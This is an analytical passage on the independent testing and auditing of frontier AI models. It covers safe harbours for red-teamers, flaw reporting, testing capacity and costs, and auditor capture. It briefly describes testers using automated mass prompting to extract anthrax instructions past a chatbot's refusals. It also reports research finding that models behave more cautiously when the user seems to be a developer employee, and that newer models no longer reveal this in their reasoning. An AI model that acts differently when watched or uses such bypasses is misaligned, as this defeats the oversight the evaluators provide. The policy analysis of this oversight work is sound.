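Two American laws make such threats credible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. Neither law clearly covers someone who only uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, but a doctoral student is unlikely to want to risk a lawsuit while the question is unsettled.

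Developers of language models have a simpler way to stop outside researchers. They can suspend the accounts that users generally need. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers and found that their terms of service prohibited much outside research, such as bypassing safeguards. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The worst offender was Midjourney, which makes an image generator and repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model reproduced other people's images. Southen wrote up the findings with Gary Marcus, a witness at the 2023 Senate hearing.

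Longpre and colleagues think that fear of suspension affects which questions researchers ask, and that some choose tamer attacks or share a serious flaw only with a few friends. This is plausible, but the evidence is informal. It comes from conversations among Longpre's team and their colleagues, including Southen, and the team acknowledges that it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

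Researchers can avoid account suspension by testing models with public weights on their own machines, as many did with Meta's Llama 2. As a result, however, outsiders may know most about the models that are easiest to study, rather than the most capable or widely used ones.

Outside researchers also need computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025. One of them, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources of computing. None of the five projects that compared models' abilities had secured computing beyond its current work, so none could be sure of testing the next model. Computing is not the only obstacle, however. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but a team in Barcelona designed and analysed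 it, and the African co-authors got credit only for collecting images.

### The proposed remedies

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. These rules would usually require researchers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for a fixed period, often 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

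Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for ordinary security research in 2024, but reserved "sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified, so these gave little protection to someone whose findings embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that developers run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

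Criminals may pretend to be researchers. The legal promise not to sue handles this fairly well, since it covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules, and it gives no protection from criminal charges. The technical promise to keep researchers' accounts open is riskier, because a developer that lets an impostor extract instructions for a pathogen can't take them back. Advance approval seems much better for that kind of research, even though it excludes people without connections.

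Researchers protected by a safe harbour still need somewhere to send what they find. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a plan for this by 34 specialists in AI, law and security. A researcher would fill in a standard report with the system's name, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and, for harmful outputs, how often they occur. A coordination centre would then pass the report to every company the flaw might affect, and later to the public. Developers would also pay bounties for a wider range of flaws than the security faults most of them pay for now.

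The centre may be the most useful part, because the same attack often works on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only OpenAI about it leaves Google's and Anthropic's users exposed.

Neither plan gives researchers more access than a customer has. In 2021, Raji proposed that regulators arrange data access for certified outside auditors, with a national incident-reporting system and a board to oversee the auditors. The EU has done something similar for social media. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, but the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no equivalent right for AI models.

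#### What developers have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else takes such action. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older policies often left out, but adoption is voluntary.

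OpenAI and Anthropic have kept more control. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects its own network of red-teamers and assigns their work, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. This is reasonable while the company is fixing a dangerous flaw, but a company could easily use such a request to delay publication of a flaw that is only embarrassing.

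According to Kalkar and colleagues, both companies went further in September 2026, promising to put independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges to examine models before release. Disputes have already begun over what these evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports such arrangements, but warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or become close to its staff. Buolamwini and Gebru never needed this kind of access, and an academic who gains it through one of these posts may lose the freedom they had.

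Developers had meanwhile become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new measures and companies in 2025. The index also found too little third-party involvement in testing.

### Could a release decision depend on outsiders?

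Suppose an official must decide this month whether a developer may release a new model. The official needs someone to test the model first for every ability that would be a reason to stop the release. Outside researchers have no duty to do any of this testing. They may be busy, out of money or more interested in another model. Academics also have a reason to prefer trying a new kind of attack to repeating an old test, even when the old test matters more.

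Differences in researchers' funding and experience matter less when others can check what they find. If a graduate student reports a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a weapon, the developer or a state institute can try the prompt. Having many testers also helps. If each of the 2,244 people at DEF CON had had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw, there would have been an 89% chance that at least one of them found it.

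But if outside researchers report no flaws, the official learns very little. The model may be safe, or the researchers may all have tried the same three tricks, in which case their chances of finding a flaw were not independent. A clean result is only as reliable as the tester who produced it, and approving a release requires a clean result. The objection to relying on outside researchers therefore applies to approving releases, but mostly not to warning officials about flaws.

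Adan and colleagues provide some evidence on how far money and access could change this. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computers, data, funding and access to the model. Only two of the twelve projects gave African researchers a high degree of independence, and in both the researchers controlled the design and the resources. One of the two, the SAfriSenti study, had no external funding and used university hardware with some rented computing. Researchers who controlled only the design were at most partly independent.

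Adan and colleagues admit that the result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics, and a rich American university might do better. The distinction is still useful because it explains why free computing credits from a developer are a weak foundation for outside testing, since the developer can stop providing them.

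Government institutes can be dependent in the same way. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of ten state institutes and found no record that Kenya's or Canada's institute ever ran the models. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the exercise used the leading institutes' scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's institute, which was best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring.

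Timing is harder to fix than funding. None of the African projects that compared models' abilities had access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late to inform the decision to release it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers one way to get earlier access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must also give evaluators deep access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. A university laboratory could qualify, but it would work on the developer's timetable and under strict confidentiality, so in that role it would be much more like a hired auditor than an outside researcher.

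Late evidence can still affect later decisions. An attack that works on one model often works on its successor, so a flaw that a researcher publishes in March can become a test that the next model must pass in June. This will happen reliably only if someone with authority is obliged to respond to outsiders' reports. The EU's scientific panel can issue alerts that start an official evaluation, and it could take up such findings, but no rule requires it to.

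## Expertise, scale and cost

Outside researchers can find dangers that others miss, but nobody can make them test every important model on time. A government that wants this done has to employ testers itself or require developers to hire them. People who prefer licensed private auditors often say the state lacks the expertise to test models well.

One argument for licensing private auditors is that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the developers do, while private firms can hire specialists and pay for new methods faster than an agency can. On this view, a state that is bad at testing can still set goals and judge which firms meet them, so it should license private firms and leave the testing to them.

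### Knowing the models

Developers know more about their models than governments do. Clark and Hadfield wrote in 2019 that much of the expertise on AI's risks was inside corporate laboratories, and that few of the people designing public regulation had technical training. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute still received no information about how developers train their leading models.

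Developers know more about their models than the state does, but they also know more than private auditors do. Like the state, METR has never built a frontier model, and it doesn't know how OpenAI trained one unless OpenAI tells it. The developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to make them share it with whoever does the testing, but it is not a reason to prefer a private tester to the state.

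Testers can also get past a model's safeguards without inside knowledge. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step method. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

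Auditing a company's practices may take a wider range of skills. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role found on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. This seems too strict for testing whether a model will help a terrorist, since the anthrax testers didn't need an expert in running data centres. It is more plausible for judging how a developer trains and monitors its models. Either way, a private firm would need the same people as an agency.

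### Hiring and paying specialists

The claim that private firms can hire and invest faster is stronger. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the science of evaluation is new and its value uncertain. Start-ups are used to investing under such uncertainty, whereas agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in a new field.

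Clark and Hadfield supported a similar claim by comparing research budgets. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. This again compares the state with a developer, but a private auditor doesn't have Alphabet's money and must rely on fees or donations.

Britain's AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, spread over several years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its American counterpart, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the British institute, but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy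 and operations.

The budget of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, gives some idea of what private expertise costs. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't do audits, so a working auditor would also have to pay for computing and secure premises. A single METR inquiry, into OpenAI in 2026, used about $400,000 of computing.

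The EU's AI Office has more legal power than either institute but may have fewer people who can run tests. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that only about a fifth of the 50 posts the European Commission advertised to enforce its Digital Services Act were technical. That law has different needs, but if the AI Office hires similarly, it will depend heavily on the outside experts the AI Act lets it appoint.

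#### Pay

Staff at the British institute below the level of senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). That maximum is slightly above the average for a deep-learning engineer on Glassdoor in 2024, which Stein and colleagues put at $182,000, but far below what frontier developers pay. Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some of them call it a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay permanently.

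A private auditor may pay its staff more than the state does, but only if its clients' fees cover the difference. Both also recruit from the same small group of people. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 calculation by a Georgetown University observatory that only 2% of AI research is about safety. Kahn writes that developers often hire away the few people who have the technical and governance skills to audit them. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, thinks auditors can get around the shortage by building mixed teams from accountancy firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities.

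#### People who move between the three

Clark and Hadfield imagined in 2019 that OpenAI's safety and policy team might leave to form a start-up that sold regulatory tools. Many experts did leave, but they mostly went to non-profits and governments, before any law created a market.

At least some people will take a large pay cut to test models outside the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, for example, left OpenAI and founded METR, which grew out of ARC. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had also worked at OpenAI, and in April 2024 the US government announced him as head of AI safety at its new institute. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. But there may not be enough such people to staff several competing auditors as well as a state institute.

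#### How a state can lose its experts

The American centre shows how quickly a government can waste expertise. It got a new director in April 2026, who was out within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well as his own agency. ABC News reports that other staff have left too. In October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

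Congress may also limit how many experts the centre can hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would give the centre a basis in law but cap its number of "critical technical experts". The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap, then withdrew his amendment because nobody knew the right number. A private firm that needed ten more virologists could try to hire them.

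The claim that governments can't hire and invest is therefore fairly accurate for the United States but mostly wrong for Britain. The two governments differ so much that a general rule about the public sector is not very useful.

### Can a state judge work that it can't do?

Setting a goal for models takes less expertise than testing whether they meet it. A legislature can decide that models must not help anyone make nerve agents, even if it doesn't know how to test whether they do.

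An official can easily confirm a failure that an auditor reports, but judging a pass is much harder because the official has to work out which attacks the auditor should have tried and whether it tried them properly. This takes roughly the same knowledge as running the test. Thurnherr and colleagues add that people often can't interpret a result accurately unless they know a lot about the test's design.

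Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme needs such experts in government. The scheme might let the government employ fewer of them, but they would have to be about as good as the auditors' experts.

Stein and colleagues are more optimistic and think a public body that mainly supervises private auditors can employ more generalists, but their figures only partly support this. Technical specialists make up less than 40% of the public staff who oversee private checks on radio devices and credit ratings, but 70–90% of those who oversee company accounts and the cybersecurity of power grids. These percentages are rough because some come from counting job types on an agency's careers page.

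Supervisors also have to keep their skills up to date. Stein and colleagues recommend that state institutes audit some advanced models themselves, partly to learn how. If a state delegated all its testing, after a few years it might have nobody on staff who could judge whether an auditor was careful. So the state needs some of its own testers even if private firms are better at testing.

### How many public testers?

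Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They took other American industries, estimated how many public employees worked on audits in each, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

In aviation, for example, they counted about 1,820 public staff for an industry with $63 billion of revenue. That is 29 for every billion dollars, or about 720 for an industry the size of AI. The same calculation gave about 160 using medical devices, about 340 using cybersecurity for power grids, and between 1,250 and 2,000 using cybersecurity for nuclear plants. They concluded that advanced AI would need hundreds of staff, because it may be about as dangerous and uncertain as some of these industries and a few companies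 dominate it.

They call this a first, simplistic estimate and admit that an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. If AI companies' revenue quadrupled, the estimated number of auditors would also quadruple, even if the companies released the same number of models.

Some of the inputs are also weak. Where Stein and colleagues couldn't find out how many people did audits, they often divided an agency's staff equally among its tasks. The nuclear figure also seems wrong. They give 36 staff and $0.36 billion of revenue, which is 100 staff per billion dollars, but they used 67. Using 100 would raise the nuclear-based estimate to 2,500.

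The figure for accounting, by contrast, is misleadingly low. It includes two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's appointments and budget, but leaves out the board's own staff, who inspect audit firms. This makes it look as if a government can supervise private auditors with almost no staff.

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts how much work it takes to audit a single advanced model. Three worked for developers, three for regulators, three for non-profit auditors and two for universities. Their answers varied widely, but they are a better starting point because they estimate work instead of revenue.

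### Testing 24 frontier models a year

If six developers each made four major releases a year, there would be 24 models to test. The experts thought that, if models turn out to be very dangerous, red-teaming one would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and drawing out its hidden abilities would take another 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the results would add 3 to 20 people, and managing the project would add 2 to 5.

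This comes to between 25 and 225 person-months per release, or roughly 100 to 900 tester-weeks if a month is four weeks. A middle value of 300 tester-weeks seems reasonable, since it is three times the low figure and a third of the high one. Suppose also that a tester works 45 weeks a year and costs between $460,000 and $800,000 a year. The lower cost is AVERI's budget per person, and the higher one is the British institute's annual budget divided by 100 employees.

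| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester-weeks per release | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Tester-weeks per year | 2,400 | 7,200 | 21,600 |
| Full-time testers | 53 | 160 | 480 |
| Cost per year | $25–43 million | $74–128 million | $220–384 million |

These numbers leave out studies of how people use a model and how it affects society, which the experts thought could take just as long. They also leave out audits of a company's governance and security.

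In the low case, the British institute's current technical staff would be more than enough if they did nothing else. In the middle case, it would need about 50% more technical staff than it has. A single government could afford either. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 22 testers at the lower cost, enough to test three of the 24 releases to the middle standard. But it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most were presumably much smaller or relied on staff from other agencies.

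Peak demand for testers is a bigger problem than the yearly average. If testers have a model for only 30 days before release, as under Trump's June 2026 order, 300 tester-weeks of work requires about 75 people at once. Three releases in the same month would require 225, even though 160 could do the whole year's work. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep some spare capacity, or a list of accredited experts from universities and companies they can call in quickly. Either would help, though a list is less useful if every testing organization in the country relies on the same people.

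### Testing thousands of products

Suppose the government also wants audits of 10,000 products that other companies have built on these models, such as recruitment software, medical chatbots and customer-service agents. If each product needs two audits a year and each audit takes four tester-weeks, the total is 80,000 tester-weeks a year, or about 1,780 full-time testers.

A government could in principle hire that many people, but it would struggle to find enough who understand hospitals, banks, schools and other fields, and the mix it needed would change every year. If the number of products doubled, the agency would have to persuade the legislature to double its budget, while private firms could take on more clients and staff. Other industries seem to follow this pattern. Stein and colleagues note that the US government can't test every radio device itself because there are too many kinds,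 so private bodies do most of the testing.

A large volume also makes private auditors easier to supervise. Suppose 20 private firms share the 20,000 product audits, and the government repeats 2% of them. The government would then repeat 400 audits a year, or 20 per firm, which takes about 36 public staff. If a firm misses a serious fault in one in ten audits, the government has an 88% chance of finding at least one miss within a year (1 − 0.9^20).

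With frontier models, a 2% sample would be one release every two years. Even if the government repeated a quarter of the tests, it would check only six releases a year, or two for each of three auditors. It would have a 19% chance of catching an auditor that missed a serious danger in one release out of ten. These six checks would take 40 public staff in the middle case, more than it takes to supervise all 20,000 product audits.

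Delegation therefore saves the state a lot of work on products, where it replaces about 1,780 public testers with 36. It saves much less on frontier models, where it replaces 160 with 40, and those 40 would still have to be top experts. The figures depend on my assumptions, but scale alone would make delegating frontier tests attractive only if the state were much worse at testing than private firms.

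### Who pays?

The state can pay for testing out of taxes, charge the industry a fee, or make each developer pay a private auditor.

When taxes fund testing, developers, including small ones, pay nothing, and nobody has to negotiate a price before a test. But the public then pays for a risk that companies create and profit from. Thurnherr and colleagues mention the argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost because they stand to gain the most. Each country also has an incentive to let others pay. Britain's tests of American models benefit people in France and Japan who contribute nothing to them, and Clark and Hadfield warn that governments collectively may underinvest in oversight for this reason.

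Legislatures may also choose the wrong amount. The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI, enough for about 43 testers at AVERI's cost per person. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, enough for about 215, but withdrew that amendment too. According to Roll Call, he said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. The centre's current budget covers less than half of even the low case.

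Under an industry fee, the developers pay but the government still chooses the testers. In the middle case, six developers would each pay $12–21 million a year, less than 1% of what the FRONTIER Act's "very large" developers spend on AI. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both state institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. The mix is sensible because a body funded by only six developers would be short of money if one refused to pay. The government should also avoid charging per release, since the testers would then lose money whenever a developer cancelled one.

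Private contracts cost developers about the same, $3–5 million per release in the middle case, but the government would still have to pay its 40 supervisors. Private testing would therefore cost more in total unless the firms could do the same work at least a quarter more cheaply than the state. They might cut costs that much by automating more of the work, but they might also do it by testing less. The main attraction for a finance minister is that most of the cost no longer appears in the public budget.

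The price of an audit matters much more for a small company. At AVERI's cost per person, a four-week product audit would cost about $41,000, though ordinary product auditors should charge less than frontier specialists. Two such audits a year would take about 8% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $1 million. A fee based on revenue would be easier on small companies than a contract at the market price, because large companies would pay most of the total.

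### Competing auditors with few clients

A handful of frontier developers might just be able to pay for several auditors, but competition would make testing more expensive. In the middle case, each auditor needs about 75 testers to finish one release within 30 days. Three auditors would employ 225 testers for work that would keep only 160 busy, so they would have to charge about 40% more to cover the idle time. In the low case, each auditor would need about 25 testers to meet the same deadline, so three would employ 75 for work that would keep 53 busy.

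A single state institute would also need 225 people to test three releases at once, but it could assign them to any three releases. If each private auditor had two clients, an auditor whose clients both released a model in the same month wouldn't have enough staff to test both models, even if its competitors had nothing to do. It could borrow testers from its competitors, but the more the auditors shared staff, the less they would compete.

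Auditors could stay in business when there is little testing to do by selling other services. The consultancy Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, Anthropic's former contractor, in April 2024. A consultancy of that size can afford to keep specialists between frontier tests because it has other work for them. It may also want to sell other services to the developers whose models it tests, which a small non-profit is less likely to do.

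### Keeping up with new models

State testers can work quickly. The British institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. The institute was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. A private auditor with the same access might have been just as fast, so the example is better evidence for giving testers early access than for having the state do the testing.

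If developers released models twice as often, 160 testers would have only 150 person-weeks for each release instead of 300. They could keep up by reusing or automating tests. Thurnherr and colleagues explain that testers can design some evaluations to work on any model, but may have to repeat the work of drawing out hidden abilities for each new one. So automation would probably save the most time on the tests that are already the easiest.

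Private firms may have an advantage in automating difficult tests, because a firm that finds a way to do it can sell the method to every developer. But the British institute, a government body, already attacks models with automated prompts, and a government could also buy a good tool from a private firm and run it with its own staff.

More money or staff may not solve some testing problems, at least for now. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Given the same tasks, models were more cautious when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI developer, though Krywko writes that the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt,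 said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Until it does, 480 testers could all get the same misleadingly good answers, whoever employed them.

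## Capture: whom the tester depends on

A well-funded tester with skilled staff may still go easy on a model because the tester needs something from the developer or the government. This is called capture, and it rarely involves bribery. An auditor who wants to keep a client can try milder attacks, stop testing a week early or describe a worrying result mildly, all without writing anything false.

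Private auditors depend on their clients. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Government bodies need ministers to give them a budget and a mandate, and their staff may hope to work for a developer one day. In Britain and the United States, government bodies also need developers' permission to see unreleased models. Outside researchers need user accounts, computing power and grants, which a developer or a donor can withdraw.

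### What an honest report costs

Suppose a licensed private auditor has two clients, both frontier developers. Each client brings in $1 million of profit a year and would normally stay for five more years, so losing one would cost the auditor $5 million. The auditor then finds that one client's model could help terrorists make a weapon. If it reports this, there is a 50% chance that the client will move to a more lenient auditor. An honest report therefore costs the auditor $2.5 million on average.

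The auditor could pass the model instead. If the government found out, it would revoke the auditor's licence, and the auditor would lose both clients, worth $10 million. So lying is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

| | Average cost of an honest bad report | Average cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays; 5% chance of discovery | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
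| Developer chooses and pays; 30% chance of discovery | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| Government assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund; 5% chance of discovery | $0 | $0.5 million |

If the government relied on rechecks alone, it would have to repeat more than a quarter of the auditor's tests to deter false passes, even if a recheck always exposed them. When the government assigns and pays the auditor, the auditor loses nothing by reporting a danger, so a small chance of being caught is enough to deter lying.

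These figures are invented, and real auditors also care about their reputations and about not helping terrorists. But the incentive is strong enough to take seriously. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that the quality of AI audits could sink if the market had no clear rules. The White House accord puts its six signatories in the position described in the table's top row, except that their auditors have no licence to lose.

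### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested almost exactly this change. Factories there that might pollute heavily had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system and kept the rest on the old one.

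Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. The auditors knew these rechecks would happen, and in the second year their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. This held even for auditors who worked under both systems, so the improvement probably came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

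The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment because the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors skew their results when they depend on the companies they audit, and that a government can fix much of the problem. However, the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking all at once, so nobody can tell which change contributed most. A government that copied the central fund but left out the rechecks might see less improvement.

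Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, and an engineer with standard instruments could recheck one quickly. Rechecking a report that found no problems in a frontier model is mostly harder, because another expert may have to repeat the whole search. It is easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

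Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory after a bad report. An honest audit under California's voluntary scheme does not automatically lead to a penalty, so a developer might read the report and carry on as before. Better incentives for auditors would then produce more accurate reports but not necessarily safer models.

The problem also occurs outside India. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car emissions tests in which owners who could choose a testing station chose lenient ones and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

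### Auditors who have been before

In Gujarat, random assignment also kept factories from picking an auditor they already knew. Familiarity may matter even when money isn't involved. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

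This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those that don't. But Raji and colleagues cite a similar result for credit ratings, where teams that dealt directly with their clients made less accurate judgements.

Testers of frontier AI seem especially prone to this kind of leniency because there are few developers and few expert testers. The same people will keep meeting, and more often once testers work inside developers' offices.

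Rotating auditors could limit capture, but a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on rotation as mixed. One study of accountants found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change. Replacing one member of an AI testing team at a time might work better, because it would bring in someone with no loyalty to the company while keeping most of the team's knowledge of it.

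### Arthur Andersen and the board that followed

An auditor with many clients should have less reason to lie for one of them. If the auditor in the example had 100 clients instead of two, losing its licence would cost $500 million, and a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. This suggests a big accountancy firm would be a safer choice than a small testing company.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accountancy firms, is a reason to doubt that. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house specialists, objected to some of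 Enron's accounting. In 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

Andersen fell apart in 2002, when prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court later overturned its conviction, but by then the firm had effectively gone out of business. Even the risk of losing the whole firm had not kept the Houston partners honest. The threat of losing a licence has the same weakness, because it applies to the firm as a whole, while the temptation to please a client affects only a few people inside it.

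Consulting income probably made audits worse. Raji and colleagues cite research in which accountants did poorer audits for clients willing to buy other services from them later. Car testing stations with more to sell were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But another study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports on company takeovers.

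Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. It also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Act gave that job to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers.

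So the American reform kept the arrangement that the Gujarat trial replaced, and relied on inspectors to make it work. There is some evidence that inspection helps. Raji and colleagues describe a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. Raji and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI, which would set standards for audits, monitor auditors and decide whether to require auditor rotation or ban auditors from providing other services.

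The accounting board can check audits against detailed accounting rules, and it has thousands of audits to choose from when it looks for careless firms. An AI board would lack both advantages at first, but it could more easily copy the way the accounting board is funded. Listed companies and brokers have to pay for the accounting board, so it does not rely on Congress for an annual budget, and no single company can cut off its funding.

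Even an oversight board can be captured. In 2019 the accountancy firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had used secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. People at the board, including some KPMG later hired, had supplied the lists, so the firm could tidy up the files on those audits before the inspectors arrived. An AI developer or auditor that knew which hidden weaknesses a government had planted in a test model could cheat in a similar way.

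### When the state is the one captured

A government tester loses no fees when it fails a model, but it can still come to rely on the company it is supposed to check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers use some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who represented the FAA there.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House of Representatives committee investigated and reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated by mistake. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these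 employees reported what they saw as undue pressure.

The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers after Boeing objected. The managers did not depend on fees from Boeing, but they led an agency that had handed over much of its work, and Congress had repeatedly pushed it to delegate more.

The trouble at the FAA came largely from not having its own staff do the checks, so this is poor evidence against having government staff test frontier models. It is better evidence that a state may start with its own testers and gradually stop using them, because delegating is cheaper, the company knows its product best, and nothing seems to go wrong for years. China's system, in which developers test their own models, already has the same weakness.

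#### Jobs in industry

Officials may also go easy on companies that could hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests they were worse.

In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 cases against companies accused of misleading accounts. On the whole, the prospect of a job at a private law firm seemed to make the lawyers tougher, probably because a well-fought case shows future employers how good a lawyer is. The researchers also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

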